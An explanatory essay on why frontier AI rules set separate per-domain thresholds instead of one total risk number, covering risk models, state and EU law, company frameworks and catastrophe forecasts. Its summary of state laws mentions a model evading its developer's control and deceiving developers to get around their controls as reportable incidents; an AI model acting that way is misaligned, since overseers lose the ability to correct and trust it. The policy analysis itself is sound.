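# Why AI rules set a separate threshold for each kind of danger instead of one total risk number

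## What is a domain-specific trigger, and what would a single risk number be?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A single model can write software, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so it can also contribute to several quite different disasters. The companies that build these models, and the governments that have begun to regulate them, sort the dangers into domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of human control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up all the others. A domain-specific trigger is a threshold they set in advance for one of these domains. If a model crosses it, the developer has to act, by adding safeguards, telling a regulator, holding back the release or stopping development.

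The alternative is to ask how likely the model as a whole is to cause a catastrophe of any kind, and whether that likelihood is acceptable. Developers rarely ask this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that company frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and that the criteria for judging them together are often absent or left implicit.

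### Risk, and three distances from it

Safety engineers define risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Ziosi and colleagues take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. They prefer it to the broader definition in ISO 31000, which counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives as risk, including good effects.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn the definition into a calculation for the misuse of AI. For each route by which an attacker could do harm, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does. They then subtract the harm expected on that route without AI, and add up the differences over all routes. Suppose that without AI, attackers make a thousand attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and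 each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected loss rises to $30 million, and the extra $10 million is the model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds. Safeguards might reduce that to $4 million, which is the *residual risk*. The figures have to come from a *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen (the attacker gets into the network, moves through it, locks the files), with a probability for each step where one can be estimated.

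Regulators and companies use three kinds of threshold, and the main difference between them is how far from harm the measurement takes place.

A *compute threshold* is the most distant. It is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) pointed out that training compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it. But it is only loosely linked to danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, observe that some models trained with a great deal of compute are of little concern while some trained with much less could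 be dangerous, and that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, favour using risk estimates to help decide where to set other thresholds. They would keep compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

A *capability threshold* is defined by something a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one developer's weapons threshold, which a model reaches if it can instruct a non-expert well enough for that person to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Testers can look for this ability directly, which they cannot do for risk. The ability is still only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who can reach the model, how many of them would try to cause harm,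 and what stands in their way. Anterola and colleagues account for part of this with an exposure factor, which reflects how risk varies with access even when the capability is the same. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. It is lower if the developer vets its customers, and it can exceed 1 if anybody may download the model, since users can then strip out its safety features.

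A *risk threshold* directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of allowing at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Of the three kinds of threshold, this one has the most direct connection to what people care about. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, agrees in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds, but adds that risk thresholds are hard to apply to AI because the field lacks historical data and well-understood ways of failing. Analysts also cannot observe a 10% chance. They have to infer it from test scores, incident records and expert judgement, which are the same proxies again, so what they measure may be no closer to harm than under the other kinds of threshold.

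Setting a capability threshold also involves a judgment about acceptable risk. In the scheme that Campos and colleagues propose, any two of these quantities determine the third: the risk a developer will tolerate, the test score that sets off a trigger, and the strength of the safeguards required from then on. So a developer that has chosen a score and a set of safeguards has in effect also chosen a level of tolerable risk, even if it never wrote one down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the developer with the weapons line a low mark because its risk tolerance in each domain can only be inferred from its capability thresholds.

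### Unit and scope

People who defend separate capability triggers for each domain usually compare them with a single probability of catastrophe. The two approaches differ in both the *unit* of the threshold, which may be a capability (or compute as a proxy for it) or a probability of harm, and its *scope*, which may be one domain or all of them. These choices are independent, and someone has adopted or proposed every combination.

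| | One domain | All domains together |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability, or compute as its stand-in** | The model can guide a non-expert to a working biological weapon | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations (EU AI Act) |
| **Probability of harm** | At most a 10% chance a year of AI-enabled damage to critical infrastructure (Campos and colleagues) | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month (AI Futures Project) |

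The compute line is on the right of the table because it applies regardless of which danger a model might pose. European law therefore already has a threshold that covers every domain, though it isn't stated in terms of harm. The entry below it comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports that the group has proposed a cap on the existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of something as bad and as permanent) that each leading company may create, for example 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. That cap covers every domain, but the similar ceiling that Gan models covers only one, because it counts only the irreversible loss of human control.

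The unit can also vary within a domain. Anterola and colleagues compare two companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines its "High" level by what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold requires a model to help attackers enough to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

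Distinguishing the two choices matters because an argument against one cell of the table often applies to neighbouring cells too. If nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, the monthly cap on existential risk is unworkable, and the yearly limit for infrastructure may be too, even though it covers only one domain. And reasons for keeping domains separate don't by themselves justify measuring capabilities instead of harm.

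Even a full set of risk thresholds, one per domain, would not add up to a total, because the domains can measure harm in different units. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risks by economic damage and biological risks by casualties, and adding the two requires an exchange rate between dollars and casualties. Two state laws come close to setting one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues describe them, treat a risk as catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Treating those two limits as equivalent would imply a rate of $20 million per casualty, though legislators surely never meant to set one.

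### What an aggregate number could look like

The simplest aggregate number is the yearly probability of any catastrophe. It needs a cut-off for what counts as a catastrophe and a period of time, and the period is easy to get wrong. Gan shows the conversion: a steady hazard of 0.01 a month accumulates to 0.12 in a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Compare a number from the public debate. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Ten per cent over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. A cap of 1% a month sounds strict, yet it would allow each company roughly ten times that. (Extinction is also a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe,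 so the match is not exact.)

A probability of this kind ignores size once an event has passed the cut-off. Sixty deaths and sixty million count the same.

*Expected deaths* account for the size of a catastrophe as well as its probability. To calculate them, one multiplies each possible death toll by its probability and adds up the results. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if researchers could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, because more than eight billion people are alive. Expected deaths can be added across domains even where the dangers are linked, as long as no death is counted twice. But this measure treats a certain loss of eight million people as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everyone. Many people would disagree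 that these are equally bad, and a regulator that adopts the measure rejects their view.

The last form is the "FN curve", which plots the frequency of events that kill N or more people against N. Pattenden (2011) describes it in *Societal Risk Assessment*, a paper on storing military explosives. Regulators can draw a limit on the same chart and check whether the curve stays below it. The curve consists of many numbers, but it still yields one judgement for all domains together, and it keeps the information that the other two forms lose.

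An invented case shows how much the three can differ. Suppose one model would cause an accident killing 100 people once in a hundred years, and another would cause an accident killing a million people once in a million years. Each has an expected toll of one death a year. If a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths, the yearly probability is 1% for the first model and one in a million for the second, so the first looks ten thousand times worse. On the FN chart, the comparison depends on the slope of the limit. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the two models rank equally. If it falls a hundredfold, the second model ranks worse. "The total risk" can therefore mean different quantities, and whoever picks one also decides how much extra weight very large disasters should get.

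### Four reasons for separate triggers, and what they might cost

The case for separate triggers rests on four reasons. First, no one can estimate the total probability of an AI catastrophe credibly enough to base a rule on it. Second, tests are easier to design and run for one domain at a time. Third, experts in each danger should set its threshold, such as virologists for pathogens and security engineers for cyberattacks. Fourth, regulators can read and enforce a few separate thresholds more easily than one combined number. Only the third reason is purely about scope, meaning whether a threshold covers one danger or all of them. The first is mainly about the unit in which the threshold is expressed, and the other two are about both.

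What separate triggers may cost is *coherence*: whether the decisions, each reasonable by itself, make a defensible whole. Coherence comes down to three tests.

One principle is that equal risks should be treated equally. If a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a pathogen killing 10,000 people is enough to hold back a model, the same chance of a power grid attack killing 10,000 people should also be enough, unless someone can give a reason to treat them differently.

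A single risk number should also rank options sensibly. A developer might have to choose between two versions of a model, one slightly over the cyber threshold but harmless in every other respect, the other just under the threshold in every domain. Separate triggers would stop the first and pass the second, even though the second may well be more dangerous. Older risk management has a partial remedy. Under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which Ziosi and colleagues describe, an added risk can be acceptable if other risks have been reduced by at least as much. Triggers applied strictly one by one don't allow this trade.

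The remaining test is whether total risk stays within an acceptable limit. Every domain can pass its own threshold while the total exceeds that limit, and a regulator that never adds up the risks will not find out. The test also requires someone to have set the limit. Campos and colleagues think regulators should, in principle, set it through democratically legitimate processes, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft failures. They found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a limit for itself.

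## What do current AI rules actually require?

Under their own frameworks, companies mostly judge AI dangers one at a time, but the law does not always require this. Three American states define catastrophic risk by listing kinds of incident, but they let developers choose the thresholds, and a developer could choose a single one for everything. The European Union asks for a judgement on overall risk as well as on each separate risk. None of these laws sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe, either for one domain or for all of them together.

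### How three states define a catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with the RAISE Act and SB 315. The law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the three states use the same "core regulatory template". The main duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

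*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

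The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word.

The states measure harm the same way for every kind of incident, but they are less consistent about which incidents qualify. If a terrorist releases a pathogen with a model's expert help, the incident qualifies even though a person directed all of it. But an incident in which a criminal guides a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die appears not to qualify, because the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. California's legislators may not have intended this gap, since they name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern in the law's opening findings without that restriction.

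Because the limit applies to a "single incident", small harms also don't add up toward it. If a model acting alone stole $2,000 from each of a million people in unconnected frauds, the total loss would be $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the limit. The losses would count only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. A measure such as expected losses would include all of them.

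The definition puts numbers on severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". That wording presumably rules out far-fetched dangers, but a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance could both be material if thousands of lives were at stake. The reporting rules come a little closer to addressing likelihood. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This requires comparing the risk before and after, but the rules again give no figure.

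The states use a version of marginal risk. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information its model gives out if people can find much the same information publicly in "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's foundation model gives it too.

### Who sets the thresholds

SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", the mitigations it applies as a result, and how it reviews those mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires developers to describe these things "in detail".

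The states require capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds, and they allow several tiers. They don't require a separate threshold for each domain, so a developer could comply with a single threshold that covered weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control together. The American practice of setting thresholds domain by domain comes from the companies, though the law's list of incidents encourages it.

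*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains why California left so much to developers. The companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because AI is changing so fast that early rules could prove wrong. A legislature with that aim has little reason to set an acceptable level of risk at the outset, and it can leave open who should eventually set it.

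New York's penalties fit this approach. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework, but setting a threshold too high is not a listed violation.

Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and on the quality of its internal controls. The audit could expose a company that ignores its own thresholds, but it is less likely to expose one with lax thresholds, because the statute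 gives the auditor no standard for how strict they should be.

The states will aggregate some information, but only about incidents that have already happened. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with aggregated, anonymised information about critical safety incidents. The office also receives summaries, normally every three months, of each large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It will therefore have some of the information needed to estimate risk across developers, but its listed duties don't include making that estimate. California also hasn't scheduled a review of what counts as catastrophic. Its Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

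### The European tests for overall risk

The European Union's AI Act includes an explicit test for total risk, but in rules that were not written with frontier models in mind. Those rules, in Article 9, cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, in the version consolidated in July 2026, requires that both "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and "the overall residual risk" be acceptable after the provider has taken its safety measures. A system with many small hazards could meet the first requirement and still fail the second.

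Neither condition includes a figure. Legislators were willing to use numbers elsewhere in the article, where they ask providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. But they left the final decision on what is acceptable to judgement, and the provider is the first to make that judgement.

Article 9 also limits the assessment to risks that arise from the system's intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that better design or better technical information could reasonably reduce. A recruitment tool has one purpose and a fairly short list of ways to go wrong, but the hazards of a frontier model are much harder to list. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for frontier systems, because what these systems can do depends on the prompts, the tools connected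 to them and the products that other companies build on top. They add that most risk management standards for AI date from before frontier models and assume narrow systems. Article 9 is therefore good evidence that legislators think it reasonable to ask for an overall judgement, but weaker evidence that a frontier developer could make one well.

A different part of the Act covers developers of frontier models. They can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply, though following it is not conclusive proof. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, not to AI systems. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, the company is responsible for the tool under Article 9, and the model's developer is responsible for the model.

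The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the ten commitments in this chapter. Developers who sign the Code commit to analysing "each identified systemic risk", setting criteria for acceptance, and determining "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They also commit to deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. The American states require less, since none makes a release depend on a finding that the risk is acceptable.

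The plural "risks" could mean each risk separately or all of them together. Measure 4.1, the detailed provision behind this commitment, requires the developer to reach a conclusion on each identified risk and on overall systemic risk. European rules for frontier models, as written, therefore include a judgement on total risk.

The Code is much less clear about how a developer should reach that judgement. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a process in which developers identify the risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, decide whether the level is acceptable, and add mitigations if it isn't. CSET considers this far more demanding than current industry practice. But none of the Code's ten commitments contains a method for combining risks or a figure for an acceptable total. A developer could judge the total acceptable solely because each risk is acceptable,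 and arguably still comply with the Code.

### What the companies wrote

Companies sort their own thresholds by domain. The table below shows how three leading developers did this in 2025 and the marks they received in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for setting a risk tolerance. Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in February 2026.

| Developer | Domains with thresholds, 2025 | Limit on total risk | Mark for setting a risk tolerance |
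|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | None stated | Under 10% |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | None stated | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; exploratory levels for misalignment | None stated | Under 10% |

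The marks come from Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They compared twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, marking each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. One researcher marked three of the four areas and a second marked governance. Two others checked all the marks for consistency, and the team published its reasons for each mark. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall but only 39% in the area that includes risk tolerance, the lowest of the four areas.

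The marks are for documents, so a company with careful private habits and a thin framework would do badly, and a company could earn credit for having a threshold even if it was far too high. SaferAI also helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. However, the marks for risk tolerance depend less on the researchers' judgement than most, because it is fairly easy to check whether a company has written down a probability.

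None of the twelve companies stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most. It defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how large a chance of this it would accept. xAI used a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, but did not state a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. It declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, saying its thresholds there were exploratory.

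OpenAI's definition of severe harm also requires far more damage than the legal definition of catastrophe. An accident that killed 500 people would pass the 50-person threshold in all three states but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least a hundred times higher than the states'. A state that wanted to add up risk across developers would first have to get those developers to count the same events.

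In the scheme of Campos and colleagues, a capability threshold and a required level of safeguards together imply a risk tolerance, so an outsider could in principle work out a tolerance that a company left unstated. In practice, the companies' frameworks are too vague for this. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement was an exception, defined as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company gave a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past them succeed. Almost any tolerance is therefore compatible with the text, and a total across domains would be just as vague.

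Most companies monitor between two and four domains, and few explain why they left others out. Cohere, which did explain, excluded radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on how likely these dangers are too immature. None of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering unlisted kinds of danger. A total risk number built from these frameworks would therefore cover only the dangers that the companies had already thought of, and probably not all of those.

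Anthropic and OpenAI also let themselves judge their safeguards against those of other developers. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small, and it might then lower the safeguards it required. This use of marginal risk is defensible for a single company, but if several companies do the same, each can call its own share small while the combined risk grows, and no company's framework covers that combined risk. The states refuse to count a rival's model as a public source, which rules out this argument for information but not for other kinds of help, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

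This fits Ziosi and colleagues' conclusion that companies often omit the criteria for judging risks together or leave them implicit. Their evidence is a structured review of the literature on each stage of risk management, not a count of frameworks, and they describe their list of problems as illustrative. The review and SaferAI's marks are not fully independent, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is an author of both, and of the scheme by Campos and colleagues from which the marking criteria come.

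Exceptions are most likely in documents that companies write for regulators. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues did not grade because they found the older policy more comprehensive. At least one developer has copied the Code's double test into its framework and promises to judge overall systemic risk as well as each separate risk. The developer must still estimate how likely the various catastrophes are, and people disagree about whether anyone can do that reliably.

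## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to regulate by?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest argument that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to regulate by it. They accept that forecasting human extinction may be worthwhile as an academic exercise and that companies may find it useful in their own decisions, but they object to a government restricting people because of a number that no one can explain.

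### Three ways to support a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have none of the three kinds of evidence that could convince a sceptic: past frequencies, a causal model, or a record of good judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the past records of similar drivers. Choosing different records might change the estimate by perhaps 20%, a difference insurers can accept. It is much less clear which past events to compare with a country leaving the eurozone, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For human extinction through AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these comparisons provides any information about the main uncertainties,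 which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Even plentiful records may not be enough to estimate the chance of a much larger disaster. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses terrorism as an example. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the number of deaths per attack follows a regular curve. Extending this curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises against taking the figure seriously. The recorded death tolls span three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation continues for another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

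A causal model can sometimes let researchers estimate the risk of an event nobody has observed. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a global catastrophe from an asteroid because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear weapons tests also help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some forecasters estimate how much computation a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are far less certain than the astronomers', and the estimate doesn't help predict whether people would lose control of the AI.

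That leaves judgement, which people reasonably trust when a forecaster has a good record, even if the forecaster can't explain each prediction. But success at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual scoring methods barely penalise exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who face events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that it says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

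If ε is the 1% floor, the two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under it, the average penalty on those events is proportional to ε, so the gap averaged over all events is about ε². Chance shifts a forecaster's average score by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts, so detecting the gap takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, the gap is about ε³, and detecting it takes around 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or a trillion.

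These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions and so have different luck. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either rule. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. An institute with enough rare events to ask about could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration, but it couldn't show that skill at forecasting those events carries over to AI.

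Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to forecast it. The logarithmic scoring rule encourages high estimates too. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind does better to choose a figure near the top.

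Their political argument is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, an official who forbids companies to release models for anyone to download owes an explanation to the people harmed by the ban. The official can't give one if the forecaster never explained the estimate. Officials also don't always interpret such numbers as forecasters intend. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% and described this as techno-optimistic.

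### What the forecasters predicted

The largest body of evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the institute report that the 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts on various dangers. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded the accurate predictions.

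| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

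The two groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction differ eightfold for 2100 and 200-fold for 2030. People within each group also disagree, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their existing views because a forecast for the distant future was unlikely to embarrass them. The paper supports this explanation with the finding that the participants most worried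 about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and gave them eight weeks to find the sources of their disagreement. At the start, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics, a 250-fold difference. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites these starting estimates as a sign of how little agreement there is. By the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, still more than 160-fold apart. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how much experts typically differ. Still, if two well-informed groups can study each other's arguments for weeks and remain this far apart, an official has no obvious way to choose between their estimates.

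The wording of a question can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. When the institute asked 912 American college graduates for the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, as titotal recounts, it gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The follow-up both added examples and changed the format, so either could have caused the drop. One of the institute's employees expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who have thought about the question before or are more used to probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this.

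The institute has since checked some of the tournament's short-range forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. At publication, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four such AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

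This does not show that the experts are also right about catastrophe, because the institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risk. But the superforecasters' low figures still call for some caution, because they depended partly on an expectation of slow progress, and the superforecasters have so far predicted progress poorly. When the institute asked them after the tournament to suppose that human-level AI arrives by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%.

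The Forecasting Research Institute now asks about fast and slow AI progress separately. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI remains merely a capable assistant. The figures rise to 1% and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. A single probability of catastrophe would combine the two scenarios, so it would change whenever people changed their minds about the speed of progress.

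The panel agreed much more about smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. The number of deaths is close to the threshold in the American state laws, although their damage threshold is a hundred times lower. Agreement doesn't prove the estimates are right, and the public's median was only 35%. But much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on extinction being unlike anything that has happened before, which isn't true of an accident that kills 50 people.

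### Separating evidence from ignorance

In a brief for CSET, Lohn accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but proposes asking experts for something other than a probability. Risk analysts distinguish randomness, such as which face of a die will land upwards, from epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Lohn argues that the uncertainty about AI is mostly epistemic, and that a probability hides how much is unknown.

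Imagine a six-sided die with three faces visible. One has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. Since a third of the visible faces have stars, 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star. But only one face in six definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour is 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*, a term from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. At most four faces could have a star, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. The difference between Plausibility and Belief is 3/6, the share of faces that nobody has seen. If someone revealed those faces, both measures would equal the probability.

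Lohn writes an expert's view of AI catastrophe in the same form, as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C/(C + N). For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so the probability is 1/3, as before.

Suppose two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, but one has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the other has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert has no ignorance, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25, and is describing a well-understood gamble with bad odds. The second has a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, and is saying that there is almost no evidence either way. An official should respond to them differently. More research could completely change the second expert's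 estimate, but it wouldn't change the first's, because that expert already knows everything relevant.

The same method can make a large disagreement look smaller. The sceptics' 0.001 could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 0.25 from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The two groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, not a description of the groups, since nobody asked them these questions.

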